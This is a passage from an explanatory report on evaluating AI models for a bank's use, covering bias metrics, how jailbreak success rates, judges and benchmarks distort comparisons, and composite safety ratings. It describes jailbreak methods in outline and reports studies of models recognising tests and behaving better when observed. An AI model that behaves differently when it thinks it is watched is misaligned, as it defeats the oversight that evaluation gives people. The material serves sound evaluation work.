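*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) explains that this measure is practical because an auditor can calculate it from a list of who applied and who got through, without knowing who would have done the job well. Leaving out that information also makes it a poor measure of fairness by itself. A model that refused 500 people in group A and 200 in group B at random would have the same impact ratio as the model in the loan example, but it would refuse half of the reliable payers in group A instead of a fifth.

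An impact ratio and a paired test also measure different things. A model may give the same answer for both members of every matched pair and still have a low impact ratio, because the real applicants in each group differ in experience or income. The low ratio might reflect a legitimate requirement or one the employer doesn't need, such as an unbroken work history. An auditor can use the ratio to decide where to look, but then has to find the cause.

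Reviews of the law have found further gaps. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the audit must use historical data, which in some circumstances can come from other employers that use the same tool. The rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the tool, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes auditors who added checks on governance and risk assessment because they considered the ratios insufficient on their own. Two published audits with similar ratios may therefore rest on very different amounts of work.

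*Local Law 144* (2023) used theoretical examples to show that New York City's proposed measures for tools that give scores instead of yes-or-no answers can underestimate bias. Suppose an audit compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, the ratio between the groups is 1, which indicates no bias. But if men have the 20 highest scores and the employer interviews only the top 20, no woman gets an interview.

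The ratio of selection rates is unreliable when a group is small. Suppose a tool selects 30% of a large group, and each of 20 applicants in a smaller group also has a 30% chance. The tool will select four or fewer of the 20 about 24% of the time, which puts the ratio at or below 0.67. The bank should ask for the number of people behind each ratio. If it uses the model for hiring in New York, it should also ask which employers those people applied to.

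### How fair parts can form an unfair system

Even if every component passes a fairness test, the system may fail. Suppose the bank makes a loan only if the applicant passes an income check by one model and an identity check by another. Each model passes 50 of the 100 people in each group, so each has a ratio of 1. In group A, the same 50 people pass both checks. In group B, only 25 people pass both. The approval rates are 50% for group A and 25% for group B, so the system's ratio is 0.5. Testing each model separately can't reveal this, because the result depends on how many people in each group pass both checks.

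Models that discuss a case with each other add more uncertainty, because a group can show more or less bias than any of its members does alone. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) had groups of three language models discuss people's incomes or credit risk until they agreed. One measure of bias was the difference between the models' accuracy for men and for women. In one group, this difference was 0.108 to 0.115 for the models individually and 0.133 or 0.136 when they worked together, depending on the discussion format. In another, it was 0.095 to 0.109 individually and 0.077 or 0.092 together.

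Discussion usually reduced this difference slightly, but bias sometimes rose sharply, in extreme cases to about ten times that of a component model. These extreme ratios are less alarming than they sound, because even a small increase produces a large ratio when the component had almost no bias. The income test also covered only 488 people, so changes of about 0.02 may be due to chance. Madigan and colleagues still have a good case for testing the whole system, since the component scores didn't predict whether the system's bias would rise or fall.

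Fine-tuning can also remove a property that the supplier measured. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that a fine-tuned model need not inherit a fairness constraint from its base model. The base model's constraint can still affect how much accuracy the new developer has to give up to meet their own fairness goal. The paper's experiments used pictures of birds, so they can't show how large the effect would be for a language model that reads loan applications.

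A human reviewer may not correct a model's bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with help from a simulated AI that preferred certain races. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the AI's recommendations up to 90% of the time. If staff will make the final loan decisions, the bank should measure bias in their decisions as well as in the model's.

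### What only the bank can test

A supplier can't calculate the bank's selection ratio in advance, because it depends on the bank's applicants and on where the bank sets the threshold. For example, if a model's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, and group B's average is half a standard deviation lower than group A's, the ratio changes a lot with the threshold.

| Threshold | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio |
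|---|---|---|---|
| 1 below average | 84% | 69% | 0.82 |
| At the average | 50% | 31% | 0.62 |
| 1.5 above average | 6.7% | 2.3% | 0.34 |

The model is the same in every row, but it passes the four-fifths rule only if the bank accepts most applicants. A supplier's report that gives one ratio without the threshold is therefore of little use. False positive rates also depend on the threshold, and predictive value depends on both the threshold and local base rates.

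Measuring error rates for loans is difficult because the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could approve a small random sample of applicants whom the model would refuse and follow their repayments, but it would have to accept some losses. Without such a sample, it can still compare approval rates and run paired tests, but it can check predictive value only for the loans it made.

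The email reader is much easier to test, because staff can decide which department each email should have gone to. The bank could adapt its rewording test for ordinary variation by having bilingual staff rewrite the emails as a second-language writer might. It would then check whether the rewording changes the department more often than rerunning the original emails does.

The bank should also compare error rates on real emails from the two groups, because second-language customers may ask about different things, such as sending money abroad. If the model sends 5% of one group's emails to the wrong department and 8% of the other's, the bank needs about 1,050 labelled emails from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 100 from each, it would probably miss the difference and might wrongly conclude that the model treats both groups alike.

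## When two scores can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that published attack success rates often can't show that one model is safer than another, even when each rate is counted correctly. By this stage the bank may have a rate for each candidate, one from the API supplier and one from researchers who attacked the open-weight model. If the first is 1% and the second 39%, the difference may not show that the API model is safer.

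A score can be treated as an estimate of an underlying quantity, called the estimand. For an attack success rate, the estimand is the probability that a certain kind of attack achieves a certain kind of goal. A tester defines it by stating what counts as success, which population of harmful requests the test items represent, and the attack conditions, such as the attacker's access and number of attempts. Two scores are comparable if their estimands are comparable and each score validly measures its own estimand.

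Medical researchers wouldn't compare the share of patients who survive two years on a new drug with the share who survive three years on the old one. The two percentages measure different things, so a bigger trial wouldn't help. Chouldechova and colleagues found comparisons with this flaw in well-known work on jailbreaks.

### One response or 392

Their main example is a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and others about attacks on the model Llama 2 13B Chat. It introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies the settings controlling how randomly a model picks its words, and reported a success rate of 0.89. GCG, an older attack that adds a computer-generated string of characters to the request, had a success rate of 0.31.

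The researchers counted success differently for the two attacks. For Generation Exploitation, they drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the attack succeeded if the judge classified it as harmful. For GCG, they drew one response per request. Generation Exploitation's score of 0.89 is therefore roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses was harmful, while GCG's 0.31 is the share for which the single response was harmful.

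As with repeated hijacking emails, the number of attempts makes a big difference. If each response has an independent chance p of being harmful, all K are harmless with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this gives 1 − 0.99^392, or 0.98. A request that gets a harmful response one time in a hundred would therefore almost certainly count as a success under one method and a failure under the other. The bank's two figures could come from the same model. If every request had a 1% chance of getting a harmful response on each attempt, a tester who tried each request once would report about 1%, and one who tried each 50 times would report about 39%.

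Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but we can't tell from these figures. For a fairer comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest taking 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produces as it searches and counting a success if any of them works.

To test how much repetition can achieve without any jailbreak, they also sent 160 plain requests from another study to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, with the randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged harmful. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in that study had scored 88% on this model, and most had scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. But a new jailbreak that gets 50 attempts should at least beat 50 plain repetitions, and few papers check this.

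The formula can't convert an average one-attempt score into a 50-attempt score because, as with Gray Swan's break rates, the average hides how the successes are spread. Consider two invented models, each tested on 100 requests:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| How attacks succeed | Always on 20 requests, never on the other 80 | 5% of the time on every request |
| Success rate with one attempt | 20% | 5% |
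| Success rate with 50 attempts | 20% | 92% |

Model B is safer against someone who tries once but much less safe against someone who keeps trying. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in Llama 2 13B Chat. As they increased the randomness, the success rate for one attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest settings, but the rate over 49 attempts climbed because more requests had more than a negligible chance of success. The bank should therefore ask for a success rate over many attempts or for the success rate on each request.

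Testers can also combine the results of several attacks in different ways. Suppose a tester tries three jailbreak templates once each on ten requests. Template X works on requests 1 to 4, Y on 3 to 7, and Z only on 8. The tester could truthfully report 33% (10 of 30 attempts), 50% (the best template) or 80% (requests that any template broke). Researchers have called both of the last two scores "Top-1". The 50% may also be too high for new requests, because the tester chose that template after seeing the results on these ten.

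A model's scores on different types of harm may not be comparable, even within one benchmark. If a model fails more often on hate speech than on adult content, the hate speech requests may have been harder to refuse. The comparison is meaningful if the requests in each category are a fair sample of what users send, but benchmark requests are usually invented.

### Judges that make different mistakes on different models

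Even when two scores have the same estimand, the judge can distort them. If a is the true attack success rate, and TPR and FPR are the judge's true and false positive rates, then on average

E(score) = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

The correction to the MLCommons scores above used this formula with a TPR of 0.829 and an FPR of 0.297. The next table applies it to two models that are equally unsafe.

| | True rate | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Expected score |
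|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Model 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.46 |

The judge is right on 80% of responses from each model, since (0.90 + 0.70) / 2 and (0.76 + 0.84) / 2 both equal 0.80. But it labels more of Model 1's responses harmful, so Model 1 looks 14 points worse. A larger test would make the bank more confident in the wrong answer. With 1,000 responses from each model, the gap would be more than six standard errors. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports simulations in which ordinary significance tests on uncorrected judge scores too often found differences that didn't exist, while corrected tests kept false findings near the intended rate.

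*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that when real failures are rare, most of the score can consist of false alarms. With a judge that has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, a model that fails 1% of the time would score about 5.9%, and one that fails 0.1% of the time would score about 5.1%. The bank would barely notice the tenfold difference in failure rates because the scores differ by less than one percentage point.

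A tester who knows the judge's error rates can reverse the formula:

a = (score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 0.50 for both models in the table. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's rates from a sample of responses labelled by people, and calculates a confidence interval for the corrected score. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the pass mark instead of the score. If the bank accepts a true failure rate of up to 5%, and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, the pass mark for the measured score is 0.05 + (0.90 − 0.05) × 0.05, or 9.25%. The bank should set it somewhat lower, because the judge's rates are estimates. If the judge wrongly flags 5 of 100 harmless responses, its real FPR could be from about 2% to 11%.

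The labelled sample has to include responses from each model. Correcting Model 1's score with the rates measured on Model 2 would give 0.73 instead of 0.50.

Differences like these occur in real tests. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that, according to a rule-based judge, succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge put the rates at 64% and 36%, reversing which model appeared more vulnerable. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) reports that changing medical models' prompts to make them less overconfident produced a measured safety gain that varied about twofold depending on which model scored it.

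*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with 6,642 human labels of responses to attacks. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. The HarmBench judge was right on only 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain harmful requests, compared with 58% of Gemma 27B's. In one comparison, the attack with the highest apparent success rate had the lowest after correction for false alarms. That attack makes many attempts and keeps the response that a judge scores as most harmful, which creates many chances for a false alarm.

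The headline result is harsher than most testers should expect, because people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged. This left out plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The sample also can't show how many harmful responses the first judge missed. But judges' mistakes are concentrated in borderline cases, and the finding that matters for comparing scores is that judges' accuracy varies by model and attack.

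### Test items that don't represent the harm

The 160 requests in the repeated-sampling experiment were supposed to violate the usage policies of large AI suppliers. In the original study, models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any jailbreak, and with 80% to 94% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that some don't seem to violate the policies, which is a simpler explanation for the high rates than very unsafe models. One request in the "adult content" category is about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, and it's hard to see what rule an answer would break.

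They then checked all ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. Complying with one would clearly have violated the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Many asked only whether the model could do something, such as write campaign material. Llama 3 refused the one request that was a clear violation. A model that refused only that request would have an attack success rate of 90% in this category without clearly violating the policy.

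These requests also make the 83% result a poor measure of how dangerous Llama 2 is, though it is still good evidence that repetition raises scores. Before relying on any benchmark, someone at the bank could read 20 randomly chosen items and ask whether it would matter if the assistant complied. This takes less than an hour and needs no technical skill.

### Test items that leaked into training

A model may score well because it saw the test during training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check for this on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark whose tasks come from public code. Another model questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, changing its approach over up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original human-written fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks.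 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It has since estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, so a less contaminated benchmark isn't necessarily valid.

In security tests, a safety filter can score much lower on new prompts than on public ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten filters on 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best filter overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The accuracy of another filter, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

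Young suggests that contamination may explain the 57-point drop, but the public and new prompt sets differ in other ways. Many of the new prompts disguise harmful requests as business or research tasks. The public set includes hundreds of harmless conversations, while 135 of the 145 new prompts are harmful, so a filter that lets most prompts through would do worse on the new set even if neither set was in its training data. The drop therefore does not measure contamination, but it is still a good reason not to choose a filter by its score on public prompts.

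Leaks make comparisons unfair because they don't affect all models equally. A model may score lower if its supplier removed the benchmark from the training data than if the supplier left it in. A supplier's old and new versions may not be comparable either, if the benchmark entered the training data in between. The bank can avoid most of this by writing its own test emails and keeping them private, although an API supplier will receive a copy each time the bank runs the test.

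### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will score better than it behaves in use. Many models can recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from safety and capability tests and some from real use, and asked questions such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. The AUROC for telling the two apart ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. They also found that the ranking could change depending on which models had produced the real-use transcripts.

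A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) added different sentences about the situation to 200 harmful requests and tested 35 open-weight models. When the sentence said that a grader would assess the response, the average rate of harmful compliance fell from 18.0% to 13.2%. With a cruder judge that looked for keywords, the rate fell only from 17.9% to 17.4%.

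This looks as if the models behaved better because they thought they were being tested, but compliance fell even further, to 12.2%, when the added sentence said that the situation was real. The models may have become more careful whenever a prompt stressed that the answer mattered. A hidden test also contains no such sentence, so the experiment can't show how much recognising a test changes ordinary benchmark scores.

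*Claude Opus 4.6*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Anthropic suppressed internal signals associated with recognising tests in the model of that name. The model became modestly more likely to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from an operator. Anthropic concluded that the model might take part in misuse more often in real use than its tests suggested. It also offered a more benign explanation: checking whether it is being tested may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would also run this check with real users.

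A single test score can't show how often a model will fail in use. A model that fails 2% of the time in a test might fail 2% or 10% of the time in use. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proves a general version of this and argues for restricting what testers claim from such scores. The bank can reduce the problem by making its test look like normal work. It could hide instructions in copies of real emails, with realistic account data and the same tools and prompts as in the product. If one candidate does much worse on this test than on a public benchmark and the other doesn't, the benchmark comparison was probably misleading.

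### Sampling error

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) ran each test three times with different random seeds, and only 79% of the tests gave the same verdict every time. Averaging removed most of this noise, and overall scores from different seeds correlated at 0.98 or higher. A benchmark can therefore give a stable total even though the bank can't rely on the result of any single test.

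Scores are also harder to compare when they come from fewer items, because the margin of error is wider. In Young's study, it was about 2.6 percentage points either way for all 1,445 prompts, but 8.2 points for the 145 new ones.

Testing two models on the same items can help a reader judge whether a difference in their scores could be due to chance, if the tester reports the results for each item. Suppose an attack succeeds on 12 of 100 requests against one candidate and on 20 against the other. If 11 of those requests succeeded against both, then one succeeded only against the first and nine only against the second. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time. If only six succeeded against both, the totals would be the same but the split would be six to 14, which would happen about 12% of the time.

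### How far a shared protocol helps

Testers can reasonably argue that a ranking may be useful even if the scores are wrong, as long as every model gets the same requests, the same number of attempts and the same judge. FAR.AI's leaderboard relies on a common protocol of this kind.

The mathematics partly supports the reply. If the judge has the same TPR and FPR for two models with true rates a₁ and a₂, the expected gap between their scores is

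(TPR − FPR) × (a₁ − a₂)

As long as the judge flags real successes more often than other responses, its errors change the size of the gap between two scores but not their order. If it flags 90% of real successes (TPR) and 30% of other responses (FPR), a true gap of ten points would appear as six.

Experiments also support this. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) tests how well results on a subset of tasks predict the full results of eight agent benchmarks. Across five evaluation protocols, predictions of the ranking stayed accurate, while predictions of the scores got much worse. In *Pander Score* (2026), a benchmark of how readily models defer to users' opinions, changing the judge reordered only models that were statistically tied. Across resamples of the 349 test statements, an average of 137.9 of the 138 clear differences between models kept their direction.

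Judges can rank models consistently but disagree about how high they score. In *K-Bench* (2026), three judges scored 1,602 runs by nine models on scientific requests and ranked the models almost identically, with an agreement of 0.955 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet two of the judges each gave two models an average of at least 8 points, while the third gave no model an average that high. The bank has to decide whether either candidate is safe enough, as well as which is safer, so it needs more than a ranking.

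Neither *Pander Score* nor *K-Bench* involves an attacker. Attacks can produce strange responses that confuse a judge, and the confusion can be worse for some models than others, as with Claude Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using several judges doesn't reliably fix this. For some requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong.

The choice of protocol can also decide the ranking. Model B in the invented example wins if the shared protocol allows one attempt and loses if it allows 50. Desai and colleagues scored every model on a given benchmark in the same way, yet two benchmarks in the same category, such as refusal, bias or detecting unsafe content, often produced rankings with a correlation near or below zero. Across three concepts they examined, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did. Benchmarks in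 the same category may measure different and equally legitimate things. In that case the bank needs the benchmark closest to its own use, and a shared protocol for another use won't help.

Using the same protocol also doesn't correct for leaked test items or for models recognising a test, since only one of the models may have seen the benchmark. Chouldechova and colleagues add that an identical procedure isn't always necessary. To compare toxic speech in English and French, for example, testers need one definition of toxic speech but different test items, and perhaps different judges.

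The reply therefore works best against the objection about 0.89 and 0.31. It removes differences in counting and any judge errors that are the same for every model, but not errors that depend on the model. The bank can work out how much those remaining errors could matter. If two models have the same true rate, the expected gap between their scores can't be larger than the difference in the judge's TPR or the difference in its FPR, whichever is larger. In the table above, both differences are 14 points, and so is the false gap. If human labels show that the judge's rates differ by at most ten points between the candidates, a gap of 30 points is too large to be explained by judge error, while a gap of five could easily be an error. Judge error would have to differ a lot between models to produce the gap of more than 43 points between the best and worst models in Scale AI's cyberattack test.

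### What a score has to state

Testers usually can't repair an unfair comparison afterwards unless they kept detailed records. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because existing logs weren't detailed enough. They also found that many papers don't clearly define how attack success was calculated.

Seemingly minor details, such as the wording of an instruction, can also raise a model's score. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search and similar tasks, and finds that most reported scores are above the median for a range of plausible instructions. A developer may have published the score from the wording that worked best without intending to mislead, but another developer who used a typical wording would look worse.

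For the bank to compare two scores, each has to come with at least these facts:

| Fact | What the bank needs to know |
|---|---|
| System | The exact model version, instructions, settings, filters and tools, and how the model was hosted |
| Success | The written rule for what counts as a failure, with examples of borderline responses |
| Items | Where the test requests came from, what real requests they represent, and whether they were public before the model's training ended |
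| Attacker | What the attacker could see and change, and whether the attacks were fixed, adapted to this model or adapted to another |
| Attempts | How many responses or attacks each goal got, and whether the score is an average, the best single attack or any success |
| Judge | Who or what judged the responses, with true and false positive rates for each model and the number of human labels behind them |
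| Counts | The number of goals and successes, the number of repeated runs, and the result for each item |
| Test conditions | What the testers did to check for leaked items and signs that the model recognised the test |

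## Combining measurements into one rating

After testing, the bank could have a dozen numbers for each candidate, and it still has to pick one model or neither. It may want to combine the numbers into a composite score, a single number in which each measurement has a chosen weight. To do that, it has to put the measurements on a common scale, decide how much each one counts and choose a formula. All of these are judgements, and any of them can change which model scores higher.

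### How the winner can change

Two hypothetical models are scored from 0 to 1 on four properties, where higher is better. Model A gets 0.9 for security, resilience and fairness, but 0.5 for privacy. Model B gets 0.78 for all four.

| Formula | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.80 | 0.78 | A |
| Average with privacy counted twice | 0.74 | 0.78 | B |
| Geometric mean | 0.777 | 0.780 | B, barely |
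| Harmonic mean | 0.75 | 0.78 | B |
| Lowest score | 0.50 | 0.78 | B |

The geometric mean is the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together, and the harmonic mean is four divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Both pull the result towards the weakest scores. HiveTrace, which runs a leaderboard of safety filters, uses the harmonic mean for this reason. A filter that catches all harmful content but lets through only half of the harmless content gets 0.67, compared with 0.75 from an ordinary average. HiveTrace says the weakest dataset defines the score for its group, but this slightly overstates the effect, since Model A's harmonic mean is still 0.75 with a privacy score of 0.5.

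Because A's other three scores are equal, only the weight on privacy affects its weighted average. If that weight is w, A scores 0.9 − 0.4w, so it beats B as long as w is below 30%. Equal weighting puts w at 25%, only five percentage points below that threshold. If every possible set of four weights were equally likely, A would beat B under about 66% of them.

A rating that weights every score equally still depends on how the tester divides up the dimensions. Equal weighting is popular because it looks neutral, and EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, for example, describes a grade that scores each dimension from 0 to 100 and weights them all equally. But if the bank runs three hijacking tests and one privacy test and averages all four, security gets 75% of the weight, even though nobody decided that it should. Similarly, if the security and resilience scores both come from the same jailbreak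 benchmark, that benchmark counts twice.

Real measurements, unlike the scores so far, aren't all on the same scale. Suppose hijacking attacks succeed against model P 0.1% of the time, and it leaks data in 20% of tasks. For model Q the figures are 1% and 10%. If the bank subtracts each rate from 1 and averages the results, Q scores higher, by 0.945 to 0.90. If it instead scores the rates in factors of ten, so that 10% scores 1, 1% scores 2 and 0.1% scores 3, P's average is higher, by 1.85 to 1.5. The first scale makes sense if every incident costs the bank about the same. The second treats every tenfold reduction in a rate as equally valuable.

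Another common method gives the worst candidate 0 and the best candidate 1 on each property. With only A and B as candidates, A averages 0.75 and B 0.25. Suppose the bank also considers a model C that scores 0.2 for security, resilience and fairness and 0.5 for privacy. Nobody would buy C, but its low scores lower the bottom of three scales, so B's 0.78 on those properties now converts to 0.83 instead of 0. A still averages 0.75, but B rises to 0.87 and overtakes it, although neither model has changed. The bank can avoid this by fixing the ends of each scale before it looks at any candidates.

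Grades that depend on a reference set of models, like those in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, can also go out of date. If MLCommons switched to a safer reference set, an unchanged model could get a worse grade.

As with bias scores, an acceptable average can hide a very weak result. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports overall safety scores from 52.4% to 86.2%, but the models averaged 95.7% on misinformation and only 24.3% on privacy and impersonation.

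### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

*Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index that combines five evaluations. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, adapted four of them from public evaluations (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) and built the fifth to test whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques.

The score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers. The harmless requests concern the same types of harm, so a model can't do well by refusing everything that mentions a dangerous subject. Refusing harmful requests counts for more because the harms are, according to Artificial Analysis, near universally condemned.

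The weight given to refusals can change which model gets the higher rating. Suppose a strict model refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while a lenient model refuses 85% and answers 95%. In a weighted average, the lenient model scores higher unless refusals get more than 71% of the weight. Favouring refusals is reasonable for requests about weapons. But a bank whose chatbot will mostly get ordinary questions might prefer the lenient model, especially if the bank adds its own filter.

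Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their suppliers' own APIs, and runs open-weight models on local machines without safety classifiers. This is meant to simulate a motivated attacker, who could download a model and leave these filters out. Customers who use the bank's chatbot can't remove the bank's filters, so the index may understate how safe the open-weight candidate would be in the bank's product. As in CAISI's tests, part of any gap between the two candidates may come from filters.

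Artificial Analysis also published a risk taxonomy for businesses, which it developed with NVIDIA and Microsoft. The taxonomy has five areas, and the index so far covers parts of two.

| Risk area | Examples in the index now | Examples left for later |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Offensive hacking | Malicious tool calls, extraction of safety policies |
| Data protection | None | Disclosure of personal or training data, model theft |
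| Content | Self-harm, child safety, weapons of mass harm | Non-consensual sexual images |
| Human-AI interaction | None | Deception, manipulative design, flattery |
| Bias | None | Profiling, marginalisation |

Artificial Analysis leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the correct response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because so much depends on context. These are good reasons, but leaving a property out gives it a weight of zero, which is also a judgement. For the bank's email reader, the two biggest risks are probably malicious tool calls and disclosure of personal data, and both are in the last column. A high score is therefore decent evidence about a public chatbot but almost none about the email reader. The company calls this version a starting point and plans to add the missing areas.

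### Ratings based on money, readiness and reputation

The bank could convert every risk into money instead of choosing weights. Enríquez (2025) argues for a similar approach in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*. Value at risk, a measure from finance, is the loss that an organisation has a stated probability of not exceeding over a stated period. Enríquez divides AI risk into data protection, fairness, accuracy, robustness and information security, and wants to model them together within specific scenarios. He objects to the coloured heat maps that many risk managers use, because AI engineers already work with numbers.

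Suppose the bank thinks there is a 2% chance each year of a data leak that costs $5 million, and an independent 10% chance of a hijacking that costs $200,000. The expected loss is $120,000 a year. The value at risk is $200,000 at 95% confidence and $5 million at 99%, so it varies 25-fold with the choice of confidence level. The probabilities are guesses, especially for a hidden backdoor.

Privacy is even harder to price because the harm to individuals is so difficult to measure. Enríquez suggests working out how data protection authorities decide on penalties, which gives the bank a usable figure for its own losses. But a kind of leak that regulators rarely punish will add little to that figure, however much it hurts customers.

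Ahi, Agrawal and Valizadeh (2026), in *Introducing the LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI) for Trustworthy AI*, combine operational and security measurements into a number from 0 to 1. Despite the name, a higher number means that a model is readier for use. The formula is

LSRI = Φ × (1 − Σ wᵢfᵢ)

where each fᵢ is a risk score from 0 to 1, the weights wᵢ add up to 1, and Φ is a multiplier that falls when the model fails security tests. For each type of failure, Φ is multiplied by 1 − αE, or by zero if that is negative. E is the measured failure rate, such as the share of hijacking attacks that succeed, and α sets how severely it counts. By default, the weights are equal. The paper works through two hypothetical deployments:

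| | Deployment 1 | Risk | Deployment 2 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | 85 ms | 0.27 | 40 ms | 0.02 |
| Requests per day | 1.2 million | 0.30 | 2 million | 0.14 |
| Required controls in place | 80% | 0.20 | 10% | 0.90 |
| Parameters | 15 billion | 0 | 15 billion | 0 |
| Updates per day | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| Cost per day | $275 | 0.28 | $850 | 0.85 |
| Successful prompt injections | None | | 24% | |
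| LSRI | 0.78 | | 0.40 | |

Most of the gap comes from factors other than hijacking. Deployment 1 would still score higher, by 0.60 to 0.53, if 24% of attacks hijacked it and none hijacked deployment 2. In Ahi and colleagues' example, α is 1, so Φ would reach zero only if every attack succeeded. Yet they say that a model can't get a safe score if it violates fundamental security boundaries, because Φ is then zero. The bank could fix this by setting α to 100, which would bring the whole score to zero once 1% of attacks succeeded.

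Some other settings would also be odd for a bank. The index treats two updates a day as the ideal, so a bank that kept using the exact version it had tested would lose a sixth of the maximum score. Averaging also lets a system score 0.66 with a response time of 150 milliseconds, at which Ahi and colleagues describe it as functionally unusable. They do say that users should adjust the weights, and that the index isn't an empirically calibrated estimate of how likely incidents are.

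Endor Labs, which specialises in the security of software components, rates models using public information about them. When the ratings launched, VentureBeat reported that they covered more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face and used 50 metrics to score security, activity, quality and popularity. Ratings like this take little enough work to cover a whole site, so they can help a developer narrow down a long list.

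Popularity is at best indirect evidence of safety. When a model has more users, someone is more likely to notice a problem, but a model can also be popular because it's free and good at its job. Attackers also imitate popular models. Activity is a questionable sign of good maintenance too. Founding engineer George Apostolopoulos told VentureBeat that ordinary open-source components get constant updates, whereas AI models are "fairly static". A bank that uses these scores should look at the security category separately, so that a high download count can't offset a suspicious file.

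There doesn't seem to be evidence that any of these ratings predicts incidents. Ahi and colleagues used hypothetical deployments, Enríquez describes his examples as very basic, and VentureBeat's account of the Endor Labs scores mentions no comparison with later incidents. The Safety Index is too new for anyone to have checked.

To check a rating, researchers would have to record the scores of many models, wait, and see whether the low-scoring ones had more incidents. Incidents are rare, so this would take a lot of models. If 1% of highly rated models and 2% of poorly rated ones had an incident within a year, researchers would need about 2,300 models in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That's feasible for Endor Labs, but not for the Safety Index with the 56 models it listed at launch. Researchers would also have to allow for how widely people use each model, since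 attackers have more reason to target popular ones.

### Rating a jailbreak instead of a model

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, which are ways to get past a model's safeguards. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, the standard system for scoring software flaws. The scale grades how much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how wide its scope is and how easy it is to deploy. It rates each jailbreak separately and doesn't rate the model as a whole.

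People who report jailbreaks want a shared severity scale because they often disagree with suppliers about how serious a finding is. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave, who has been on the reporting side as head of FAR.AI, complains that AI companies listen to reports but dispute the severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that when a security problem will never be fully solved, organisations need a standard measure of severity to decide what to deal with first.

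Anthropic had earlier published its own draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and its details show how such a rating can work. An assessor scores four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find it

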